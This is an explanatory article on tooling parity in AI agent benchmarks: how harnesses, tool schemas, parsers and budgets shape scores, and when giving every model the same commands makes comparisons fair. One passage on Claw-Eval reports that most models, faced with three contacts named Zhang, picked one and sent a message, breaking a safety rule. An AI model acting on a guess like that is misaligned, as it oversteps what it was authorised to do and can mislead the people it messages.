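# Tooling parity in AI agent benchmarks: giving every model the same commands, and when that makes a comparison fair

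## What an agent's score is made of

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files and searching the web. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks plus a way of grading the results, and developers cite benchmark scores as evidence that one model is better than another. But a score also depends on which commands the model may use, how it receives their output and when it must stop, all of which somebody has to choose. Tooling parity is the rule that every model in a comparison gets the same commands, so that evaluators can attribute differences in score to the models rather than to better tools. Researchers disagree about whether this rule makes a comparison fair.

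### The parts of an agent

The model is the trained language model, which reads and writes text. On its own, it answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls, according to the glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harness is the software around the model: prompts, tools, control loop, memory handling and stopping rules. Many writers call it the "scaffold" instead. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but it also records a broader use in which the harness is everything except the model. The broader use suits benchmark scores better because a change anywhere outside the model can affect them.

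*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, formally defines a harness as a triple of procedures (C, U, T). C selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model sees before each response, U carries out the model's actions and updates the state, and T ends the attempt. An agent is a model paired with a harness, and the grader gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1. Adding a tool changes both C and U, because the model sees a new description and the harness has to route and answer new calls.

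A tool is an action that the harness offers the model, such as running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or editing a file. The command set is the full list of tools a model may call in an evaluation. For each tool, the harness sends the model a tool schema, a machine-readable description. In OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, a schema has a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, the parameters the tool accepts, and a setting that forces calls to match the schema. A schema for a shell tool might have the name "bash", one sentence of description, and a single text parameter called "command". OpenAI inserts these schemas into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, in a syntax it has trained the model on. The schemas take up room in the context, all the text the model can read at one time.

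### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's coding agent Claude Code, follows this task from start to finish. The first tool call goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the programmer's request, the system prompt and the tool schemas.
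2. The model writes a call. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a call consists of an identifier, the name of a tool and an input that fits the tool's schema. Here the tool is Bash and the input is "npm test", the command that runs the project's tests.
3. A parser, a piece of code that turns the model's output into something executable, picks out the tool's name and input.
4. The harness executes the command. The model only emits a request; as Anthropic's *How tool use works* has it, "The model never runs anything on its own."
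5. The harness adds the output, a report of three failing tests, to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.

On the second turn, the model calls the Read tool on auth.ts and its test file. On the third, it calls Edit to change auth.ts and Bash to rerun the tests, and all three pass. Its next response is text with no tool call, which ends the loop.

A session can end when the model gives a text-only answer, or when it reaches a cap the programmer has set on turns or spending. Anthropic points out that a cap of two turns would have stopped this session before the edit. The same model with the same tools would then have left the bug in place, and a benchmark would have recorded a failure.

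The parser can matter just as much. EvalScope, a software package for running benchmarks, can read calls in one small coding benchmark either as structured objects or, for models that can't produce those, as text between backticks. If a model writes the right command in a form the parser doesn't accept, the harness doesn't run it. The harness also determines whether the model gets another try.

### How a coding benchmark grades the work

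When an agent stops, the benchmark grades what the agent has left behind. The evaluation harness, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls it, is the software that hands out tasks, records attempts and computes scores. It is separate from the agent's harness. An adapter is the code that connects the agent's harness to a particular benchmark, and it can greatly affect the score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

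Most coding benchmarks grade with hidden tests. In SWE-bench, the family of benchmarks that set the pattern, each task comes from a real bug report or request in a public software project. The agent gets the text of the report or request and the code from before the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests, both hidden from the agent. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second set pass both before and after a correct fix, so they catch changes that break something else. The agent solves a task only if its code passes every test in both sets, and the pass rate is the share of tasks it solves.

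This kind of grading doesn't depend on how the agent reached the result. An agent that edits a file with a dedicated editing tool gets the same grade as one that makes the same edit with a shell command, because the resulting files are identical. Evaluators can therefore put agents with quite different tools on one leaderboard, and readers can easily miss that the tools differed.

Three benchmarks come up again and again in the argument over tools:

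- SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects, which software engineers screened for faults.
- SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released as a harder successor, has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, by the count of CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation).
- Terminal-Bench sets whole technical jobs, such as building the core of the Linux operating system from source code or training a machine-learning model.

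SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both have serious faults. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026, after finding tests that reject correct solutions and signs that models had seen some of the tasks in training. It recommended Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after an audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. According to the AI vendor Morph, Scale released a second version of Pro with 642 validated public tasks on September 22, 2026. Giving every model the same tools does not fix a bad test, so errors in these benchmarks affect even a perfectly controlled comparison.

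### Where two agents can differ

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the factors besides the model that can change an agent's result, from the wording of the prompt to the state of the web on the day of the test. Sorting these factors into seven layers helps with the question of tools.

| Layer | In the bug-fixing task | Does tooling parity fix it? | Does a shared harness fix it? |
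|---|---|---|---|
| Task environment | The code, the installed packages, access to the network | No, the benchmark does | No, the benchmark does |
| Permitted actions | Running commands, reading and editing files | Yes | Yes |
| Tool schemas | The names, descriptions and parameters of Bash, Read and Edit | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt | The system prompt and the wording of the request | No | Yes |
| Parser | How output becomes a call, and what happens to a malformed one | No | Mostly |
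| Loop and memory handling | Retries, planning steps, what to drop when the context is full | No | Yes |
| Budget | Limits on turns, time and money | No | Mostly |

Permitted actions and tool schemas are separate layers because a model with only a shell can still read and edit files with shell commands. Without Read and Edit, the agent above could still make the same repair, but it would have to write different text to do so, and some models may be better at writing that text than others. Tooling parity therefore requires the same tools and tool descriptions for every model, as well as the same permitted actions.

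A shared harness, one harness used unchanged for every model in a comparison, goes further and fixes the prompt, the loop and the memory handling. It still can't remove some differences. Zhu and colleagues note that identical model weights can give different outputs on different inference engines, the programs that run a model, and that a cloud provider's content filter can reject a request before the model receives it. A benchmark that looks only at final answers may count the rejection as a failure to solve the task. Providers also differ in the schemas they accept and in how they parse calls, which is why the table has "mostly" for the parser. An equal budget of turns need not mean equal time or cost.

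Native harnesses, which developers build for their own models, are at the other extreme. Examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Two agents in their native harnesses may share only the task environment.

### A score belongs to a pair

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write B(M,H) for the benchmark score of model M under harness H. A leaderboard with one number per model reports B(M,H) for a particular H, often without naming it. The harness can change the score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a public terminal benchmark that lists the same model at 52.1% under one harness and 57.8% under another.

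In this invented example of what can go wrong, two models, M1 and M2, take the same benchmark under two harnesses that differ only in their command sets. H1 offers only a shell, while H2 offers the shell and a file editor. The table gives pass rates for H1, and then for H2 under two assumptions about what the editor does.

| Invented pass rates (%) | H1: shell only | H2: shell and editor, if the editor helps both models equally | H2: shell and editor, if the editor helps M2 more |
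|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 50 | 60 | 52 |
| M2 | 46 | 56 | 60 |

Start with the supposition that the editor helps both equally, and imagine an evaluator who gives the editor to M2 and only the shell to M1. The scores are 56 and 50, and M2 looks better by 6 points (percentage points of pass rate). Yet M2 is 4 points worse than M1 whenever the two have the same tools. The apparent lead breaks down as

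B(M2,H2) − B(M1,H1) = [B(M2,H1) − B(M1,H1)] + [B(M2,H2) − B(M2,H1)] = −4 + 10 = 6.

The −4 is the difference between the models, and the 10 is the effect of the editor on M2. Tooling parity is meant to remove the 10. If both models have only the shell, M1 leads 50 to 46; if both have the editor, it leads 60 to 56. The choice of command set changes both scores by the same amount, so it hardly matters for ranking the models.

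The choice of harness matters a great deal if the editor adds 14 points to M2's score and only 2 to M1's. M1 still leads by 4 points with the shell alone, but M2 leads by 8 with the editor. Both comparisons obey tooling parity, yet they rank the models in opposite orders. The 12-point difference between the gains comes from the interaction, the part of a score that depends on the pairing of model and harness beyond the average effect of each. Requiring equal tools can't remove the interaction, because both models already have equal tools in each comparison. Researchers with scores for many models under many harnesses estimate it by splitting up the variance.

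This can happen when a developer has trained its model on a particular tool. Anthropic, for example, tells programmers that Claude calls the company's own published tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, because Claude's training included thousands of successful attempts with those exact schemas.

Reversals also occur in real scores. Zhang and colleagues ran three models with similar leaderboard scores under three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came first under the most minimal harness, with 55.0%. Under a harness with better memory handling, shorter tool schemas and retries, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 came first with 59.0%. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.1, led with 65.5% under a harness that added self-checking and recovery from errors. These results are limited evidence about tools, since the harnesses differ in much besides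 their schemas. Some of the margins are also tiny. Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 by half a point, or one solved task in 200 attempts, and three of the six reversals that Zhang and colleagues count depend on a gap of that size. Still, nothing in the way agents work rules out the pattern in the right-hand column of the invented table, and an evaluator who has tested only one command set cannot tell which column applies.

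Benchmark maintainers have not settled on one response. The SWE-bench team built its original leaderboard to rank systems with any harness, and later added a "Bash Only" leaderboard on which every model gets the same minimal harness and a shell. Zhu and colleagues consider both designs legitimate and say that they evaluate different things, complete agents in the first case and models under a stated setup in the second. This distinction doesn't fully settle how to compare models, which is what most leaderboard readers want to do, because a shared setup can suit one model better than another. Nearly everyone would give the models the same tasks and grading, but it is less clear whether evaluators should also hold equal the commands, the whole harness, or the effort spent finding the best harness for each model.

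## The case for giving every model the same commands

The simplest way to compare two models is to change the model and leave everything else alone, and several groups of evaluators do this. CAIS runs every model on SWE-bench Pro in the same plain terminal harness, rather than the developers' own harnesses, "to ensure a fair comparison". *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft benchmark in which agents write rules for detecting cyberattacks, used a single agent design for 16 model configurations "to isolate model capability differences". *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 300 office, media and consulting tasks, gave 14 models the same harness and tools, with no model-specific prompts or retry rules.

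### The argument

The reasoning behind these choices goes roughly like this:

1. An agent's score on a set of tasks depends on the model, the harness and chance.
2. In this comparison, every model had the same tasks and the same harness, including the same commands.
3. The difference between two models' scores is too large for chance to explain.
4. So the difference comes from the models, within that setup.

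Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and careful engineering can make the second true or nearly true. The third fails more often than a ranked list suggests. On Claw-Eval's workflow tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averages 81.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 80.6%, while a typical model's score varies by about 1.2 points from one trial to the next. The 0.7-point gap is too small to show which model is better, but the 12-point gap between Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 is large enough.

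The words "within that setup" carry a lot of weight. To see why, leave chance aside and write a score as a sum:

B(M,H) = overall average + a(M) + b(H) + c(M,H)

Here a(M) is the average effect of the model, b(H) is the average effect of the harness, and c(M,H) is the interaction. Now subtract the scores of two models in the same harness:

B(M2,H) − B(M1,H) = [a(M2) − a(M1)] + [c(M2,H) − c(M1,H)]

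The harness's average effect cancels because both scores contain it. If the models had run in different harnesses, the gap between their scores would also include b(H2) − b(H1), and a reader with only the two scores couldn't tell how much of the gap came from that term. The interaction terms don't cancel, so the evaluator learns how much better M2 does than M1 in this harness. It is fair to credit the models with that difference because swapping them produced it, but another harness might give a different number.

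Several ordinary explanations for a gap disappear along with b(H). The winner can't have had a web browser that the loser lacked, or a search tool that returned the ten relevant lines of a program while the loser had to read whole files. Equal commands are enough to rule out both explanations, but ruling out a vendor's other engineering, such as a year spent tuning prompts and retry rules, also requires a shared harness.

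None of this implies that a model has a true score independent of any harness, or that the winner in one harness will win in all of them. The software developer Simon Willison notes that the shared prompt on SWE-bench's "Bash Only" leaderboard makes for a fair comparison but leaves the quality of the different harnesses unmeasured. A company choosing between Claude Code and Codex also needs to know how good each harness is.

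### Comparisons without a shared harness

In the first week of September 2026, four companies released models and published scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark: 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) points out that these scores don't come from one controlled experiment and that the companies disclosed only part of their setups.

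AutomationBench, another benchmark from the same announcements, shows the danger more clearly. Anthropic's table gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 19.6%. Meta's table gives the same two models 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus 5 leads in both tables, yet a reader who took its score from Anthropic and Sol's from Meta would put Sol ahead by almost 20 points. Marie suspects differences in the benchmark version, harness, tools, budgets or scoring, so the tools may explain only part of the gap between the tables. Marie accepts quoting a published score when the setup is the same. But a company may give its new model the newest harness and a long search for good settings, then fill in its rivals' rows with older numbers from elsewhere.

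Same-harness results used to be scarce. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier runs of 12 model configurations on nine benchmarks. They found only two benchmarks on which anyone had run four or more of those configurations in the same harness. On GAIA, which sets questions for general-purpose assistants, people had submitted Claude 3.7 Sonnet in more than twenty harnesses and GPT-5 in about ten, but the two models had only one named harness in common. The count slightly overstates the scarcity, since Kapoor and colleagues run the official leaderboards for two of the nine benchmarks, and it covers models from 2025 and before. Their own runs took 21,730 attempts and cost about $40,000, which may help explain why companies copy each other's numbers.

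Ye and colleagues decided against testing in products such as Claude Code and Codex, although running every model in one commercial harness could save an evaluator some work. The products differ in how they divide work into tools and in when they retry, so a score from one partly reflects its maker's engineering. They also change between releases, and after an update nobody can reproduce the old score.

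The point about engineering is a strong objection to testing each model in a different product, but a weaker one to testing them all in the same product, because the models then share the engineering. Ye and colleagues overstate this when they write that two other benchmarks, by tying their tests to a full agent product, make it impossible to credit the model. If every model runs in the same release of the same product, b(H) cancels just as it does in Claw-Eval. The point about updates still applies, because a leaderboard that adds models for a year needs a harness that doesn't change in that time, and a company has no reason to freeze its product for that purpose.

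Another worry is home advantage, meaning that a comparison run inside Claude Code or Codex might favour the host company's own models. CAIS found that GPT-5.4 solved 54.7% of SWE-bench Pro tasks in Codex and 50.5% in the plain terminal harness. This result is consistent with home advantage but doesn't establish it, because CAIS ran only OpenAI's models in Codex, and other companies' models might have gained as much. In the notation above, home advantage is a large c(M,H) for the host's models, and this term doesn't cancel. Evaluators who build a neutral harness hope to keep it small.

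### How much one missing tool can matter

Giving every model the same tools matters only if tools make a real difference to scores. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. In a CTI-REALM task, an agent might have to write a rule that catches attackers scheduling commands to run later on a Linux machine. The agent can look up published reports on similar attacks, inspect tables of activity logs, run queries on them and submit its rule, for a total score between 0 and 1. The researchers removed the tools for finding and reading the reports, kept the prompt word for word, and ran five strong models on 25 tasks, and all five scored lower than they had with the tools.

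| Model | All tools | Without the report tools | Drop | Drop apart from the marks for finding a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high reasoning) | 0.613 | 0.536 | 0.077 | −0.03 (a gain) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.612 | 0.462 | 0.150 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 0.545 | 0.412 | 0.133 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 0.533 | 0.456 | 0.078 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 0.482 | 0.364 | 0.117 | 0.02 |

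The benchmark awards 12.5% of the total score for finding and analysing a relevant report, so an agent without the report tools gets zero for that part. The last column excludes this part of the drop, using the published weights and the rounded changes in the other parts of the score. Very little of the drop remains, and Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the rest of the work without the tools. The quality of the finished rules fell for every model, but only by 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The unchanged prompt also still included the instruction to find a report, so some agents may have wasted effort looking for one they couldn't get. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the reports are essential for good detection rules, but these numbers don't support so strong a conclusion.

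For the parity argument, however, the total score matters because leaderboards show the total. Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5 by 0.07 when both have all the tools and by 0.12 when neither has the report tools. When only Opus 4.6 lacks the report tools, GPT-5 scores 0.545 and Opus 4.6 scores 0.536. That gap is well within the noise, but Opus 4.6 has lost a clear lead without any change to either model.

The ablation also shows that the ranking of two models can depend on which tools they share. GPT-5 is slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 with the full set and behind it with the reduced set, so an evaluator who gives both models the same tools still has to decide which set to use.

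A more dramatic example comes from a vendor and should be treated with caution. Zhang and colleagues report that adding one search tool, WarpGrep, to otherwise identical infrastructure reversed the ranking of the open-source MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. They cite Morph, which makes WarpGrep and sells access to it. Morph (2026) reports that the tool added 2.1 to 2.2 points to the score of every model in its internal March 2026 runs on the 731 public tasks.

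The two models' gains differed by a tenth of a point, which is less than one task in 731. If both had the tool, MiniMax could have overtaken Opus only if the two were almost tied without it. More likely, the comparison was between MiniMax with WarpGrep and Opus without it. That would fit Morph's advertising on an earlier page, *SWE-bench Pro*, which says the tool "can make an open-source model outperform the frontier ones".

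The reversal is better evidence for parity than for interaction between model and harness, which is how Zhang and colleagues present it. A tool that helps every model equally involves almost no interaction. If the likelier reading is right, one model got an extra tool and its rank changed. WarpGrep is also an unusual tool because it is itself a trained model. It searches the code in its own context window and returns only the passages it selects as relevant. MiniMax's score with WarpGrep therefore depends on two models, one of which Morph trained.

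### Somebody has to design the shared harness

One objection is that sharing a harness doesn't make it neutral. Its designers chose the tools, prompt and limits, and Zhang and colleagues point out that such choices interact with the traits of particular models. For example, a harness with only a shell and a tight limit on turns will favor a model that writes long shell commands correctly the first time.

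Claw-Eval could be suspected of favouring Claude, because Ye and colleagues modelled it partly on Claude Code, and its Bash, Read and Edit tools have the same names as Claude Code's. They offer two pieces of evidence that it doesn't. First, other companies' models lead on some groups of tasks. GPT-5.4, for example, has the best pass rates on the multimodal tasks overall (video, documents, images and visual coding). Second, the harness rejected 1.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's tool calls for not fitting the schema, against 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rejection rates do show that the Claude models have no special advantage in producing valid calls here, but not that the models use the tools equally well, since a valid call can still be clumsy. The multimodal results don't rule out an advantage for Claude either, because a favoured model could still lose on those tasks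 if it is bad at reading images.

Defenders of parity can accept all of this, because they have only ever claimed that M1 beats M2 in this harness, with these commands and limits. Zhang and colleagues do not advocate a single standard, but they accept a fixed harness as one of two valid ways to compare models, provided that evaluators disclose it. Ye and colleagues have released their code, so a sceptic can read the conditions, or change them and rerun the test.

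Scale AI's leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro shows why it is useful to disclose differences in setup. Morph describes the leaderboard as running every model through identical scaffolding, but also points to footnotes that contradict this. When Morph checked in September 2026, the top three entries on the public tasks had run in a different harness from the rest, and some entries had a limit of 50 turns while others had 250. The footnotes let readers avoid comparing a 50-turn score with a 250-turn score and crediting the whole gap to the models.

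A claim published with its test conditions is honest, but it may not help people who work under other conditions. Few programmers will ever use the plain terminal harness that CAIS chose, so a ranking from that harness helps them only if the models would finish in much the same order in the harnesses they do use. The only way to find out is to run the models in those harnesses too.

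## How a shared command set is built and enforced

Evaluators who want to give every model the same commands first have to choose them. Existing designs range from a single tool that accepts any shell command to long lists of narrow functions for one kind of work. Evaluators then have to prevent every model from using anything else, which is difficult.

### One shell tool

mini-SWE-agent, the harness behind SWE-bench's "Bash Only" leaderboard, offers the model one tool. *mini-swe-agent 工具与环境*, a programmer's notes on the code in Chinese, reproduces the whole schema: the name "bash", the description "Execute a bash command" and one required text parameter called "command". The model gets no separate tools for reading files, searching code or browsing the web.

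*You don't need long context* (2026), which uses this harness for its coding tasks, describes the loop. The harness sends the task in the first message. The model replies with one shell command, and the harness runs it and adds the command, its output and any error to the conversation. This repeats until the model submits its work. In the earlier bug-fixing example, the model might send `npm test` and get back the three failures, then send `cat auth.ts` to print the file, a `sed` command to change the faulty line, and `npm test` again.

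Each command runs in a new subshell that closes when the command ends. If the model sends `cd src` and then `npm test` as separate commands, the tests run in the original folder. To run them in `src`, the model has to send `cd src && npm test` as one command. Changes to files persist between commands. According to *Nano SWE Agent*, the project's page on the Python package index PyPI, running each command independently makes the agent more stable and makes it easy for evaluators to run many copies in sandboxes.

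mini-SWE-agent also does no context management. Every step adds to the conversation and nothing drops out of it, so a researcher who reads the log sees exactly what the model saw. On a long task, though, the conversation can outgrow the context, and this happens sooner to a model with a small one.

*ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild whole programs, uses mini-SWE-agent because it has no hand-made tools or prompts that could favour a particular model. Even a minimal harness involves choices, though, so the paper's claim that differences in performance can be attributed directly to the models is too strong. The harness stops any command after three minutes and warns the model when fewer than 20 steps or 10 minutes remain. If a command prints more than 10,000 characters, the harness shows the model only the first and last 5,000. This limit hides the middle of long files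 from a model that prints them whole, but doesn't affect one that prints 50 lines at a time.

The name "mini-SWE-agent" doesn't specify which commands a model gets. When Gulati (2025) reviewed the code in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, the harness ignored the models' function-calling feature and extracted commands from ordinary text. The current code has separate parsers for structured calls and text. *Harness-Zero* (2026) uses an adapted version whose only tool, "execute", also runs one shell command at a time. But its sandbox includes an extra program that starts a helper agent, and up to four helpers can work at once. A list of tools would show one entry for each version, even though only the *Harness-Zero* version lets the model delegate work.

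SWE-bench puts a version number beside each "Bash Only" result. The maintainers may make general fixes and clarify the prompt's wording, but they don't tune the setup to raise scores. They also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero for every model that supports the setting.

Terminus 2, the reference agent of the Terminal-Bench project, gives the model a single tool: a tmux session, which is a terminal that stays open between calls. The model operates it by sending keystrokes. If the model changes folder, later commands run in the new folder. The model can also scroll, move through menus with the arrow keys or work inside a text editor, all of which are awkward or impossible when every command starts a new shell.

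A log in one of Google's code repositories, probably from Terminus 2, shows GPT-4o working on a task to create a file called hello.txt. The harness sends the model the current terminal screen, and the model replies with a short analysis, a plan and one set of keystrokes: `mkdir test_dir` followed by a newline, with a duration of 0.1 seconds. The newline stands for the Enter key, and the duration sets how long the harness waits before it checks the screen again. The instructions also let the model wait without sending any keystrokes, which is useful when a program takes a long time to build.

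Unlike mini-SWE-agent, Terminus 2 manages its context. According to the agent's documentation, Harbor's *Terminus-2*, the harness pauses when the model has room for fewer than 8,000 more tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). One helper then summarises the history, a second sees only the summary and asks about whatever seems to be missing, and a third answers from the full history. The main agent continues with the task, the summary, and the questions and answers.

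The summarization rule is the same for every model, but its effect depends on the model's context size. A model with a 128,000-token context will reach the threshold much earlier than one with a million-token context, and will spend more of a long task working from summaries. Evaluators can also switch summaries off, change the threshold, cap the number of turns, or have the model write its calls in JSON or XML format. Reports of a "Terminus 2" result therefore need to list these settings. Terminal-Bench (2025) introduced the first Terminus as a neutral test bed designed "without any particular language model in mind", but designing it that way doesn't establish that it suits all models equally.

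### A fixed list of functions

Many harnesses offer narrower tools. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested mini-SWE-agent alongside OpenCode, which has separate tools for reading, searching, finding, editing and writing files. Typed tools aren't necessarily a better shared command set than a shell, but they give the designer more control, because a function for reading a refund, for example, can't also install a program.

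tau-bench, a benchmark of customer service in a simulated shop and a simulated airline, works entirely this way. A second model plays the customer, and the agent under test talks to it and calls functions that act on the company's records. The benchmark then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Without a shell, the agent can change the records only through the functions on the list, so the list really is complete.

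Claw-Eval, the suite of office, media and consulting tasks that Ye and colleagues built, combines the two approaches. Every model gets eleven built-in tools:

| Purpose | Tools |
|---|---|
| Running shell commands | Bash |
| Handling files | Read, Write, Edit |
| Searching files | Glob, Grep |
| Using the web | BrowserScreenshot, WebSearch, WebFetch |
| Handling media | ReadMedia, Download |

Models also get functions for the services that a particular task needs. The benchmark simulates 19 services, including mail, contacts, a calendar and a customer database, and 191 tasks use them in 57 different combinations. Because the commands differ from task to task, "the same commands" here means that every model gets the same ones on a given task.

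In one task, an email asks the agent to tell "Manager Zhang" about Friday's budget review. The agent looks up the name in the contacts service and finds three people called Zhang, in Engineering, Marketing and Finance. An agent that picks one and sends the message breaks a safety rule and scores zero for the task. Nine of the 14 models did this in all three attempts. The simulated mail service logs requests, so the grader doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it sent.

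Claw-Eval's harness has no per-model branches, meaning code that runs for some models and not for others. A programmer may be tempted to add one when a model keeps putting a date in the wrong format, because three lines of code can correct it, but that model then gets help the others don't.

Identical code could still suit one family of models better, so Ye and colleagues counted the calls that didn't fit the schema. The harness rejected 3.3% of calls across all 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5 Turbo (1.3%) and MiMo V2 Pro (1.4%) had lower rates than both Claude models. DeepSeek V3.2 had the same rate as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a lower one than Claude Opus 4.6.

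But these six models have the lowest rates, and Ye and colleagues don't report rates for the other eight. If all the models made about the same number of calls, the other eight would average about 4.7%, more than twice the rate of Opus 4.6. The schemas may suit some of those models rather badly. OpenAI's model, GPT-5.4, is one of the eight, so readers can't tell from the published rates how well the schemas suit it.

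Rejections also catch only the crudest mistakes. Ye and colleagues had a model classify 648 cases in which some model failed a workflow task on all three attempts. In 17.6% of them, the harness accepted a call that contained a wrong value, such as the wrong recipient. Only 2.5% came from choosing a tool that couldn't do the job.

### Scripts against copies of real services

Writing a typed function for everything an office program can do takes a long time, and the resulting schemas fill up the context. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) instead gives every model a scripting layer. The model writes Bash or Python code that sends requests to Slack (messages), Box (files), Linear (project management) and Google Calendar. The benchmark's 224 tasks use a total of 108 endpoints, which are operations that a service offers to other programs, such as deleting a file.

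The services are copies. The sandbox intercepts all network traffic and sends it to replicas, which Pysklo and colleagues built from the services' public documentation and checked against the real ones. A replica doesn't have to work like the original inside. If f is the real service and g the replica, the requirement is

f(r, S) = g(r, S) for every request r that the tasks use and every state S.

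The same request in the same situation has to produce the same reply and the same change to the data. Every attempt starts from an identical copy, which a live Slack account couldn't guarantee.

One of the Box tasks tells the agent to search for text files about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis. The search should find two copies, one in the history folder and one misfiled in the root folder. The agent has to delete the misfiled copy, read the other and, if it mentions Argentina, add the tag "Latin_America". This takes at least four requests. A model might send the search from a short Python script, read the two file identifiers in the reply, and then write a second script for the rest. Another model might do the whole task with shell commands.

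The grader ignores these differences. It takes a snapshot of every table in the database before and after the attempt and lists the rows the agent added, deleted or changed. For this task, the list should contain one deleted file and one new tag. If the agent deleted a second file, that would also appear in the list.

This design gives the models a lot of freedom while keeping the external services fixed. Its weakness is that the replicas need to match the real services only for the requests that the tasks use, so a model might try an unusual request that is valid on the real service but missing from the replica. A script also has no schema listing the available requests, so the model must have learned them in training or read about them. This makes the documentation part of the command set. Pysklo and colleagues recognised this and ran separate experiments on how access to the documentation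 affects performance.

### One loop for many benchmarks

The designs so far give models equal tools within one benchmark. But each benchmark tends to have its own prompts, call format and stopping rules, which complicates comparing a model's results across benchmarks. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, converted seven benchmarks, including tau-bench, into a common format and ran them through one harness.

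The format is a triplet of instruction, tools and environment. For a question about a database, the instruction is the question, the tools let the model query the data, and the environment is the database itself. The harness creates a separate copy of the environment and starts its standard loop. It sends the model the instruction and the tool schemas, executes the model's calls one after another, and returns the results. It then passes the final answer and the final state of the environment to the original benchmark's grading rule. The tools and instructions still differ between benchmarks, but every benchmark uses the same system prompt, error handling and method of calling tools.

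Some tasks depend on the live web, where a page can disappear between one model's attempt and the next. For these tasks, evaluators can replace the web with saved copies of pages so that every model has access to the same evidence.

Conversion changes the test, however. On database tasks from the older benchmark AgentBench, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 36.7% in the original setup and 63.3% in UniACE, although Zhu, Li and colleagues kept the original tool functions and grading rule. That 26.6-point difference is larger than most gaps on a leaderboard. The run records suggest that most of the gain came from the call format. The original harness made models write actions as text and often failed to parse them, whereas UniACE uses structured calls.

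UniACE also shows that a benchmark's published results may not match its stated rules. Zhu, Li and colleagues limit each agent to 20 steps, but they report an average of 34.6 steps for DeepSeek V3.2 on a set of telecom tasks and 27.0 for GPT-3.5-Turbo on a card game. Perhaps the limit restarts after each message from a simulated customer or opponent. Whatever the reason, anyone who reran these tasks with a flat limit of 20 steps would be running a different test.

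### What to hold constant and what to record

No evaluator can make everything equal. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, are unusually explicit about where they stop. They ran 15 models with downloadable weights on 24 invented tasks, from booking a train to matching invoices, and drew up what they call a contract:

| The same for every model | Different between models, but on record |
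|---|---|
| The task and the information the agent may see | How the model splits text into tokens |
| The tools and permissions | The template that turns a conversation into model input |
| The limits on context, output, requests and tool calls | How much the model reasons by default |
| The scoring | The machine and the software that ran the model |

The agents run in OpenHands, an open-source harness, with its usual terminal, file editor and browser switched off. In a customer-service task, for example, the agent can look up an order, read the returns policy and submit a refund, but it has no shell for doing anything else.

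In some runs, the first refund request gets the reply that the refund is pending. The reply is the same in both versions of the task, but the refund has gone through in only one of them, so the agent should check the order's refunds before trying again. An agent that repeats the request without checking will sometimes refund the customer twice. Every model faces both versions in the same sequence. If random failures decided which agents got the misleading reply, the test would be unequal even though every model had the same command schemas.

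Zhu, Wang and colleagues enforce the contract with software. They compute a fingerprint of the harness and task code, a short string that changes if anyone edits a file. A scored run can't start unless the fingerprint matches the frozen one. A separate program between the harness and the model counts every request and blocks any that would exceed a limit.

Before the freeze, the researchers ran all the tasks with a model that wasn't in the comparison. It kept repeating the same malformed calls because two error messages didn't explain how to fix them, so they rewrote the messages. Descriptions of a benchmark's tools rarely include error messages, but these are often the only help a model gets after a bad call. Better messages probably help the models that make the most bad calls more than the others, so an edit halfway through the comparison could have changed the ranking.

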